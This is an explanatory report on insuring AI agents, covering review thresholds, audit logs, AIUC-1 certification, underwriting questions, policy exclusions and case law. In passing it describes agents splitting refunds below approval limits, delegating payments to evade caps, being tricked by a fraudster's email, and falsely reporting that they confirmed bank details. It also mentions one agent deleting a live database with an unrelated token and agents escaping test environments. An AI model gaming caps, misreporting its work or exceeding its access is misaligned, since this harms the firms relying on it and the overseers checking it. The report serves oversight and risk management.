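Suppose the developer replaces the model and the refund agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The break-even point for review falls from $214 to about $71, so the retailer's $200 threshold is now too high. The retailer can detect the increase in errors by checking 1,000 refunds after the update, at a cost of $1,500. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would find about seven at a 1% error rate and about 21 at 3%. To run this check, the retailer must know about the update, so its contract should require the developer to give notice.

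The deployer should rate combinations of tools as well as each tool alone, because adding a tool can make an existing permission dangerous. For example, an agent that reads supplier emails can do little harm until it can also make payments. Then a fraudster's email can lead it to pay the fraudster.

Introducing an agent in stages makes such problems easier to contain. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave coding agents to its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It developed central logging and further controls before extending the agents to other agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends introducing agents gradually, and reducing an agent's autonomy again if it fails.

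### How the procedure goes wrong

If refunds averaged $40, reviewing all 300,000 would cost the retailer $450,000 a year and avoid $84,000 of ordinary errors. Reviewers would also have less time for the large refunds, which can cut their catch rate from 70% to 20%.

One sign of this is a long queue that staff clear in bursts. Another is a growing number of standing permissions, as people try to avoid the prompts. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, a person's approval of a command can last indefinitely, although the system can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Auditors of such an agent should count the standing permissions as well as the approvals.

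Small actions can add up to a large loss. The bookkeeping firm lost £90,000 in payments of £900, each below its £5,000 per-payment cap. A £2,000 cap on total payments to any new account would have stopped the third payment and limited the loss to £1,800.

An agent may also split a payment. If a $600 refund needs approval and a $200 refund does not, an agent told to resolve complaints quickly may send three refunds of $200. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this specification gaming: achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Splitting shows up as a cluster of amounts at or just below the threshold, or as several payments to one person within a few days. A reviewer who sees one refund at a time will miss both patterns, so someone has to look at the totals.

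**Delegation to other agents.** A refund agent that reaches its cap might pass the payment to the retailer's accounts agent, which has no such cap. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, and the log shows an ordinary payment by the accounts agent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation. Typical signs of this are payments that nobody can trace to a customer's request, and agents that appear in the logs but not on the firm's register.

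The directorate recommends that organisations record every delegation in a register, give it an expiry date and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard suggests preventing agents from silently inheriting wider permissions from the agent that directs them. The retailer should also enforce its refund cap in the payment system, where the cap applies no matter which agent sends the request.

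## Recording oversight and proving it to an underwriter

The online retailer can show an insurer its payment system's settings to prove that its agent's refunds never exceed the price of the order. It is harder to prove that somebody thought about a $600 refund before approving it. For that, the retailer needs records that its staff and systems made at the time.

### What a useful record contains

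In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) told the Financial Stability Board what an agent's "execution records" should include. For the bookkeeping firm's payments agent, they would cover:

- the inputs, and anything the agent looked up, such as the supplier's email and the bank details on file;
- each tool call, with its details and result, such as a £900 payment that the bank accepted;
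- the identity and permissions the agent used;
- the result of each automatic check, including any payment that the cap blocked;
- each human approval, override or exception;
- what happened as a result, such as a complaint from the real supplier that nobody had paid it.

HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, also wants the log to include the model version, so an investigator can find out whether errors began with an update.

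For each approval, the firm should record the reviewer's name, the time, what the screen displayed and which documents the reviewer opened. A court will want to know whether the reviewer could have noticed a problem such as a new account number. The record should also state which actions the approval covered. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that blanket approvals of all future operations of one type "effectively remove human oversight" from them. If a clerk clicked "always allow" in March, the log may list a June payment as authorised by a human even though nobody looked at it.

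The firm also needs dated records of its stop-control test results and of every change that called for a reassessment. A successful stop test in January is weak evidence about an agent that gained a second payment tool in May. AIUC recommends classifying near misses by detection method, time to detection and the control that limited the loss. An entry showing that a clerk stopped a false invoice is better evidence of the clerk's value than many routine approvals.

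An underwriter has less reason to trust a log that the firm's own staff can edit. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends searchable records that nobody can change without leaving evidence.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggested logging the reasoning that a model displays as it works. AIUC objected that this can give false assurance because, as an annex to the draft acknowledged, the displayed reasoning may not match the steps the model took.

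Suppose the payments agent wrote "confirmed the new bank details with the supplier" before it paid the fraudster. If the log contains no call or email to the supplier, the agent did not confirm anything. An investigator can establish that from the tool calls but not from the agent's explanation. AIUC would let firms keep reasoning summaries as a supplement if they treat the summaries as unverified.

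AIUC adds that storing the full reasoning may create risks to privacy, security, trade secrets and legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential legal advice. For example, an agent that has read a lawyer's letter might repeat the advice in its reasoning, where many more people could see it.

### Records can help the other side

Anyone who sues a firm can also use the records it keeps for its insurer. Just as UnitedHealth had to produce internal records in the nH Predict case, the bookkeeping firm might have to give its approval logs and test results to its clients' lawyers.

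Records of unfinished repairs are especially damaging. AIUC wants an assurance record to list open findings, and exceptions with expiry dates. If the firm's list said "agent accepts changed bank details, fix by 1 March" and the fraud happened on 10 April with the flaw still unfixed, the clients' lawyer would have little need for an expert witness to show that the firm knew about the flaw and missed its own deadline.

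Keeping no records is usually worse, because the firm could not show that it had taken care and might be unable to prove to its insurer what had happened. Once a firm expects a claim, deleting relevant records can also lead to court penalties. It is better to keep factual logs routinely and involve a lawyer before anyone writes an analysis of who was to blame. The law may protect an investigation that a lawyer directs for expected litigation from disclosure, but it rarely protects ordinary business logs. AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, includes guidance on preserving evidence for legal review in its plans for security breaches.

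### What underwriters ask

Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association on 21 April, suggested seven groups of questions for proposal forms, the applications on which insurers decide whether to offer cover. The association represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, began with who checks the system's output and what their qualifications are, followed by the training given to users. The other questions cover:

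- whether clients consent to the use of their confidential data, and whether the system is open or ring-fenced;
- licensing of the output;
- how contracts divide the risk and limit liability;
- disclaimers for third parties;
- protection against cyberattacks.

These are sensible questions, but none asks how much output the reviewer checks, how long they have or whether they can stop the system. A clerk with four approvals a day and a clerk with four hundred could give the same answers. An underwriter can add those questions and ask for evidence:

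| Question | Evidence the underwriter can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the output? | Names in the approval log, compared with staff rotas | Whether they read it |
| What are their qualifications and training? | Certificates and course records | Whether these help them catch errors |
| Is confidential data ring-fenced? | System settings and the supplier's contract | Whether staff also use other tools |
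| How much do they check? | The number of actions compared with the number of approvals | Whether the log is complete |
| Do they catch errors? | Results from seeded errors | How they handle unfamiliar errors |
| Can they stop the agent? | A dated test with the time of the last action | Whether it would work at night |

Reviewers' qualifications are among the easiest answers to verify but also among the least informative, since even the advanced programmers in the coding-agent experiment missed many silent defects. An underwriter who can ask for only one document should probably ask for the reviewers' results on seeded errors, because those results measure how well they catch mistakes.

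Many insurers require human oversight of their own AI tools. In the LMA's (2026) survey of Lloyd's market firms, 62% of the 39 respondents made it mandatory for AI outputs and decisions. About 54% had assigned each AI system to a named person or team, and 36% had not yet fully defined who was accountable. Most of their uses were still simple, such as summarising reports and writing meeting notes. Like a proposal form, the survey relied on firms' descriptions of their own rules and did not test whether reviewers caught errors.

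### What AIUC-1 requires

A certificate could spare each underwriter from examining every agent. AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt at a certificate for agents. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board, contains 51 current requirements on subjects such as security, reliability and accountability. Some requirements are optional. Within each requirement, AIUC also uses "should" for core controls and "may" for supplemental ones.

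| Control | Status in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its tool calls | Core |
| Require human approval for sensitive actions | Supplemental |
| Log inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store the logs securely | Core |
| Record the full chain of actions, including human approvals | Supplemental |
| Make logs tamper-evident | Supplemental |
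| Flag high-risk outputs for human review | Optional requirement |
| Let users pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional requirement |

Human approval of sensitive actions is therefore still supplemental. A company that chooses the optional requirement on high-risk outputs only has to define and detect them, because assigning people to review them is also supplemental. An agent could receive the certificate even if no person approves any of its actions.

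That is a reasonable choice for a payments agent with tight caps, but a buyer should not take the certificate as proof of human oversight. Leaving approval records and tamper-evidence as supplemental is harder to defend, because AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that oversight should rely on auditable records that include human approvals. An underwriter who wants to check human review should ask whether the company adopted those controls.

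The testing requirements are stricter. At least every three months, outside testers must try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or exceed its role. Separate quarterly tests cover attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate. If these tests included a convincing email with new bank details, they would be more useful to the bookkeeping firm than a written policy.

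An accredited auditor also examines the company's controls, which Sensiba says include production code, configuration and logs. For the logging requirement, however, myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity* lists screenshots of the logging code or settings as typical evidence, on a 12-month cycle. That page reproduces an earlier version of the standard. A screenshot shows that logging was on when somebody took it. An underwriter can learn more by choosing a payment from last month and asking to see its complete record.

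AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate should identify the release it is based on. AIUC also ties insurance to certification. In February 2026 it issued ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, a policy covering data leaks and financial loss from false AI output, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

### One company with several roles

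AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier that fails too many customers may lose business to a more lenient one. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its own auditor.

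AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money on claims involving agents it had certified. Co-founder Rune Kvist presents insurance as an alternative to voluntary safety commitments, which AI companies are already weakening, according to Fortune (2025).

The reply would be convincing if AIUC paid most of each claim, but TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy and does not say how they share losses with AIUC. If those insurers bear most of the losses, a careless certificate costs AIUC less than its founders suggest. AIUC could still lose their support after a few bad years, but by then it would have issued many certificates. It also has less incentive to certify carefully when the certified company buys no insurance from it. An underwriter who relies on the certificate should ask what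 share of each loss AIUC pays.

Zeltser also warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can decide which agent to certify, with which tools and data. A buyer should check that the certificate covers the version it uses and ask for the latest quarterly test. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not prove that a customer has set up the agent safely. If the bookkeeping firm bought a certified payments agent and then raised its cap from £5,000 to £50,000, the certificate would be poor evidence about the new setup. AIUC also acknowledged that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

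### Pricing an agent from its action records

An insurer could also set the premium directly from the action records. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each combination of customer, task and trace (the sequence of tool calls and messages in one run). The same model might be harmless in a test system but cause expensive losses in a payments department, so a single price for all its users would be badly wrong for most of them.

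Their method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five features:

- whether anyone can reverse it;
- how much it could affect;
- how uncertain its result is;
- how late in the run it occurs;
- how clearly a loss could be attributed to it.

The irreversibility score multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that only reads a file adds no risk however large the file is. The method combines the scores for a run, giving extra weight to the most dangerous actions, and converts the total into a probability of a claim. The insurer's expected payment is then:

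Expected payment = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be attributed to the agent's actions, and ρ is the share of the loss the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the customer pays) and C is the limit. E means the average over possible losses.

Suppose the payments agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a £90,000 loss. The policy has a £10,000 deductible and a £50,000 limit, and the customer keeps no further share. The insurer would pay £50,000 on a valid claim. If v is 0.8, its expected payment is 0.001 × 0.8 × £50,000, or £40. Unclear records lower v and therefore the expected payment, but the customer may not benefit, because it could struggle to prove its claim.

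The premium adds a margin and a charge for very large losses. Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs with four types of customer. A flat price for the product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while the price based on traces differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, and some financial users received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

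The test behind those figures favours the method. The researchers' own rules determined the losses, using much of the same information as the price, so the close agreement is partly a result of the test's design. An expert review left 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the dollar amounts. No insurer has yet released claims data on AI agents that could confirm them.

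The researchers also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents to compare ways of deciding when to intervene before an action, for example by sending it to a reviewer. Their method intervenes only if the expected saving exceeds the cost, the same comparison the retailer made for its refunds. It cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% while reviewing 18.8% of runs. A panel of AI systems achieved about the same protection but reviewed 51.3% of runs.

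This result supports selective review over checking everything, but it depends on how well an intervention works, which Xu and colleagues assumed for each type of customer. They did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. If reviewers catch as few dangerous actions as Anthropic's testers did, the benefit could be much smaller.

The risk score is a modest predictor of failure. On 5,000 coding traces, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model reached 68%, but the researchers preferred a score that customers and claims staff could inspect. That is a sensible choice because an insurer may have to explain a premium or defend a claims decision.

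Accurate prices for individual runs would not protect an insurer from a faulty model update that affected thousands of customers at once. In the simulations, a heavy charge for extreme losses raised how often premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and comparable past runs, which could include the bookkeeping firm's payments agent but excludes a general assistant that can use any website.

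### The false answer in Travelers v. International Control Services

An insured can lose its whole policy over a wrong answer on its application. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in 2022. According to JD Supra (2022), its chief executive signed a form stating that the company required multi-factor authentication, which combines a password with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

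Travelers issued the policy in April, with a limit of $1 million, and ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May. Browne Jacobson reports that Travelers then found that multi-factor authentication protected only the company's firewall, not its server or other systems. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. It said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

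On 26 August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void "from its inception", with no cover for past, present or future claims, including any from the attack, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* confirms that the court entered judgment by agreement. No judge decided whether ICS had misled Travelers, so the case sets no precedent, but it is still a warning about what insurers may do.

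The law on misrepresentation varies. In Illinois and many other American states, an insurer can rescind the policy over an honest mistake if the answer was material, meaning that it affected the decision to accept the risk or the terms. Under English law, the remedies for business policies are more graduated. If the false answer was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can avoid the policy and keep the premium. If it was careless or innocent, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right answer. An insurer that charged £6,000 but would have charged £10,000 can pay 60% of the claim, or £54,000 on a £90,000 loss. An insurer that would have refused the business can avoid the policy but must return the premium.

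### "All outputs are reviewed by a person"

Suppose the bookkeeping firm had written this on its application because somebody checks payments every Friday. The statement would be false, because 49 of every 50 payments go unchecked. Like ICS, the firm would have a real control that covered only part of what the firm described. If the insurer could show that the answer affected its decision or its terms, the firm could lose some or all of its cover for the £90,000.

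Other cases are less clear. A person may review a recruitment agent's final shortlist but not its web searches or rejections. The employer might consider only the shortlist an output, while the insurer might include every decision the agent made. A clerk who approves each payment in two seconds has arguably reviewed it, though few insurers would give much weight to that review. The requirement on the ICS form was more definite, since a server either has multi-factor authentication or does not. Courts commonly interpret an ambiguous question in favour of the insured, so an insurer that wants to rely on the answer should specify which actions it means and what the reviewer must do.

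The firm could give a narrower answer that it can prove: "The agent pays suppliers on file up to £5,000 without prior approval. A bookkeeper checks one payment in fifty each Friday. Nobody confirms changed bank details before payment." An underwriter might then charge more or require a telephone call for new accounts. Either would cost the firm less than an uninsured £90,000 loss.

*Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* (Lawton, 2022) suggested that the Travelers case could change how underwriters treat answers that applicants certify themselves. An applicant's answer about its AI agents can also become wrong without anyone at the firm deciding to change how the agents are overseen. For example, after Claude Code's default setting changed in August, a firm might no longer be able to say that staff approve every command.

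Before signing, the firm's director should ask for the previous month's log and compare the agent's actions with the human approvals. If the log contains 4,000 payments and 3,100 approvals, the firm cannot truthfully say that a person reviews every payment.

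## Which existing insurance policies pay for an AI agent's mistakes

An honest application keeps a firm's insurance in force, but that insurance may not cover an AI agent's mistakes. A single mistake can fall under several policies or none.

### Reading a set of policies after a loss

After a loss, a business should read each of its policies in the same order:

1. The trigger, meaning the event that makes the insurer pay, such as a client's claim over careless work.
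2. The people and companies the policy covers.
3. The exclusions, including those in endorsements, which are pages that change the standard wording.
4. The limits, sublimits (lower caps for one kind of loss) and deductible.

The trigger comes before any exclusions because an exclusion can only remove cover that the policy would otherwise give. The bookkeeping firm's general liability policy would not pay for the clients' £90,000 even if it had no AI exclusion, because lost money is neither bodily injury nor property damage. The firm should look to its professional liability policy instead.

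Which policy applies usually depends on what the claimant alleges rather than on the technology, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick. If an AI recruitment agent unfairly rejects women, for example, the employer needs employment practices cover. If shareholders say the directors exaggerated what the agent could do, the company needs directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance.

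The second step can be a problem when the policy covers errors by the firm and its employees, since an agent is neither. The firm can reply that its clients are suing over human decisions, such as letting the agent accept new bank details. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, write that an underwriter may cover a person's failure to spot a language model's error but not a fault in the insured's own software. The firm can seek cover for a human mistake while telling its clients that its staff were careful, because a liability policy normally responds to an allegation of carelessness and the firm does not have to admit any.

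Crime insurance may not cover a payment that a fraudster tricks an AI agent into making, because cover for payments to impostors often requires that the impostor deceived an employee. The insurer Chubb warns in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* that a claim can depend on whether AI output counts as "instructions" or "professional services".

The number of claims can matter as much as the limit. Suppose 20 clients each lost £4,500 of the £90,000, and the policy has a deductible of £5,000 per claim. If each client's loss is a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing. If they all count as one claim, it pays £85,000. Many policies combine losses that have a common cause, and Francis-Pike and colleagues expect this to be hard to apply when an AI tool repeats an error. With larger losses, the insurer would be the one arguing for a single claim, because the firm would then have only one limit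 to cover all of them.

| Loss | Policy to read first | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays clients' money to a fraudster | Professional liability | Whose error it was; an AI exclusion |
| An AI system changes a recipe and customers fall ill | General liability | A generative AI exclusion |
| An agent rejects job applicants unfairly | Employment practices | An absolute AI exclusion |
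| An agent deletes the firm's own database | Cyber | Nobody attacked the firm |
| An agent commits the firm to an expensive contract | Possibly none | A bad bargain is usually a business cost |

### Silent AI cover

Silent AI cover is cover for AI-related losses that exists only because a policy does not mention AI. If a professional liability policy covers negligent bookkeeping and has no AI exclusion, the insurer has little basis for refusing a claim just because an AI agent did the bookkeeping.

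Insurers dislike this cover because they never charged for it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that nobody had priced. Insurers responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies. AI adds the danger that one fault can cause many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that passes an entire production run of defective goods before anyone notices.

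Silent cover is shrinking faster in the United States than in London. In June 2026, Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association, which represents London insurers, said AI exclusions were "not appearing in any meaningful way" (Insurance Times, 2026). He also thought cyber policies' usual definitions of a computer system certainly include generative AI. The English bookkeeping firm may therefore still have silent cover, but should check at each renewal. Fenwick warns that insurers can also remove cover by narrowing a definition or revising a standard form, which is easier to miss than a page headed "exclusion".

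### The general liability exclusions of January 2026

In the United States, many insurers base their general liability policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO made three optional generative AI exclusions available. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed their wording:

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
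|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" is a list of wrongs such as defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". An agent that runs on a large language model meets that definition even when it isn't writing, such as when it changes the ratio of ingredients in a food factory. None of the forms makes an exception for output that a person reviewed.

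*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state insurance filings up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. The count covered other types of business policy as well as general liability. A second article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents.

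That title goes further than the count supports. A record shows only that an insurer may use an exclusion in one state, not how many customers have it in their policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*: "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented." Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A business can quickly check whether its own policy has an exclusion by looking for the form numbers in the list of endorsements.

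John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. Doyle and Lam both have a commercial interest, but a bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements would probably prefer a policy with the CG 40 48 exclusion to no policy.

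### Absolute exclusions

The ISO forms do not change professional liability policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for its directors and officers (D&O), professional and fiduciary policies (the last cover people who run pension and benefit plans). It removes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

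Hopkins showed the Lloyd's market a specimen absolute exclusion in April 2026. It matches almost word for word the Berkley wording printed in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, including the definition of AI. The main difference is in the numbering. Berkley lists breaches of AI laws and official demands to investigate AI risks as separate grounds for refusing a claim. The specimen lists both under the insured's statements about AI, so a policyholder could argue that they apply only to statements. The numbering looks like a slip in the slides, and the argument would rarely help, because another clause excludes claims over any breach of a legal duty in using AI.

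This exclusion's opening words apply to any use of AI, so a firm loses the same cover whether it checks every payment or none. Clause 1(c) also removes claims over "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence", which are the failings that a client suing over poor supervision would allege. A firm with this exclusion would have to pay for its own defence even if its oversight was good enough to win the case.

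Some of the other exclusions are broader than a buyer might expect. One excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot, like the one in Air Canada's case. Another excludes claims over the insured's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. If a fraudster used AI to write an email that fooled a human clerk, the insurer could refuse the claim even if the firm had never used AI.

The exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, which arguably includes a spam filter. National Law Review points out that brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges will have to apply this definition, and few of them know how a given system works. A business that receives this wording should try to have it removed or narrowed to the uses of AI that worry the insurer.

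### "Arising out of", when a person approved the output

Suppose a factory's policy contains CG 40 47. An agent drafts a recipe change, a food technician approves it without checking for allergens, and a customer falls ill. The insurer will say the injury arose out of generative AI, while the factory will say it arose out of the technician's carelessness.

Matt Levin of Trades Coverage thinks the exclusion could apply even if a contractor used AI for only one estimate in a large project, as long as that estimate contributed to the claim. Rosanes goes slightly further and treats the connection to AI as the test, regardless of how much of the work involved AI. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management that no leading case has yet decided how courts will read these exclusions. Courts have interpreted the same phrase differently in older decisions.

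New York's highest court ruled for the insurer in *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996). The victim of an assault sued a building's owner for poor security, and the owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. The court held that the exclusion applied because there would have been no claim "but for" the assault, even though the owner's fault was carelessness. It saw no significant difference between "based on" and "arising out of". The factory would lose under that reasoning, because without the agent's recipe the technician would have had nothing to approve.

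California's Supreme Court took a different approach in *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). A man had filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily, then drove over rough ground with the gun in his hand. The car hit a bump, the gun went off and the bullet paralysed a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The court read the exclusion narrowly and held that the policy covered the injury, because filing the trigger was a careless act that did not depend on the driving.

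The technician's approval fits the filed trigger poorly because it caused harm only through what the agent had written. The factory would have a better argument if the technician had also left the allergen off the label, because that mistake could have hurt someone no matter who wrote the recipe. A human approval is therefore a weak argument against applying the exclusion, but a separate human error may be enough to avoid it in some states.

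English law is less favourable to policyholders. In *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1973), a company had installed equipment with unsuitable plastic pipe in a factory, which burned down after someone switched the equipment on and left it unattended overnight. The company's policy excluded damage caused by goods it supplied. The Court of Appeal treated the equipment as the main cause, but added that the exclusion would still apply if leaving it unattended had been an equal cause. An insurer could similarly argue that an exclusion covering a faulty AI agent applies even if a lack of oversight was an equal cause of the loss.

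American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Impact Funding v AIG* (2016) that a term should not be read narrowly merely because it is written as an exclusion. If the wording is truly ambiguous, courts in both countries may still prefer the policyholder's reading.

An insurer may pay for an American policyholder's lawyers even if the policyholder eventually loses this argument. It may have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI and other allegations, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. If the customer sues the factory over both the recipe and dirty equipment, for example, the insurer may have to defend the whole case.

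### Cyber policies and agents that already have access

Cyber policies often pay only after a "security failure" or "unauthorised access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to find and repair weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through connected systems and exposes confidential data. The incident looks like a hack, but the policy may not cover it because the company gave the agent access.

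When a policy covers security failures, the agent's permissions can determine whether it pays. If the company had limited the agent to one server, it could argue that access to any other server was unauthorised. If it had given the agent access to the whole network, the insurer could say that the agent only used the access it was given. Narrow, written permissions therefore reduce the chance of a loss and make it easier to show that a loss was a security failure.

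PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, would have had an arguable claim under a cyber policy. The agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, so the company could argue that nobody had authorised that use. An insurer could answer that the token was valid and belonged to PocketOS. Some cyber policies avoid this dispute by also covering accidental system failures, though often only after the system has been down for several hours.

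In August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments, Reuters asked insurers how they would treat such losses. Carrier Management (2026) published the answers:

- Serene Davis of QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses stay within the cyber policy. She called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".
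- Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies, and that it is developing new cover as new risks emerge.
- Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said that insurers will need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

These answers suggest that insurers would pay when an agent steals data or shuts down a network, but none commits an insurer to pay when an agent makes a costly decision within its permissions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some insurers may treat such a decision as a non-cyber event. She added that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for these decisions and for cases where a single AI model causes losses at many companies at once.

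An underwriter can also learn little about a firm's AI agents from its cyber security. Hinton reports that Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard security measure, such as multi-factor authentication, would have helped in 329 of them. Kenneally classified the incidents herself, and her company would benefit if underwriters wanted other evidence. But the finding is plausible, because a password check cannot show whether a payment by an authorised agent is correct.

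### Policies written for AI

Standalone AI policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. They differ most in what triggers coverage.

Munich Re's aiSure covers AI that performs worse than it should. In one version, a developer guarantees customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re bears the cost if the model misses it. This suits a model with countable errors, such as one that detects faulty parts, but is harder to apply to an agent whose tasks vary from day to day.

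Armilla arranges cover on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, and the main trigger for that cover is also underperformance. In January 2026 it raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and expanded its cover for autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). Armilla says that in its joint product with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, a cyber policy pays for breaches and outages, while a separate AI policy covers an agent's actions "where no cyber event has occurred". The policies have separate limits and pre-agreed rules for dividing a loss. That could spare the bookkeeping firm a dispute over whether its loss from the fraudster's email was caused by a cyberattack on the agent or by the agent's own error. The firm would still need to ask what level of performance counts as failure, because an agent that acts on a convincing email may be working as well as its developer promised.

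Testudo, another Lloyd's business, covers claims made during the policy period. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the policy covers other people's financial losses from negligent errors in AI output, as well as injury, property damage, defamation and leaked data. A £90,000 claim from clients would fall within this cover if a payment counts as "output", so a buyer should ask for wording that says it does. Testudo planned to insure companies that use other vendors' AI, but not those that build or customise models. It also promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but gives the insurer less evidence of how well people oversee the agent. AgentInsured, an anonymous market guide, puts Testudo's limit at $9.25 million.

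HSB, part of Munich Re, designed its cover for small and medium-sized businesses. According to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, it pays for defence, settlements and judgments when a business's use of AI leads to claims of bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury. CG 40 47 excludes these kinds of harm, and HSB presents the product as an answer to the ISO exclusions. The cover would help the food factory but not the bookkeeping firm, whose clients lost only money. HSB offers it only through other insurers, which add it to their own policies once regulators approve, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

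A firm may not need a separate policy if its existing insurer will confirm cover in writing. Insurance Times' *Hiscox UK enhances technology insurance with explicit AI claims coverage* reports that Hiscox UK has added an explicit clause on AI-related claims to its insurance for technology businesses. Any oversight requirement will be in the application and the policy's conditions, so a buyer should read those as well as the advertised trigger before paying for any of these products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to certification. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* reports that cyber insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from agents that run with little or no intervention.

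### Recovering the money from the developer

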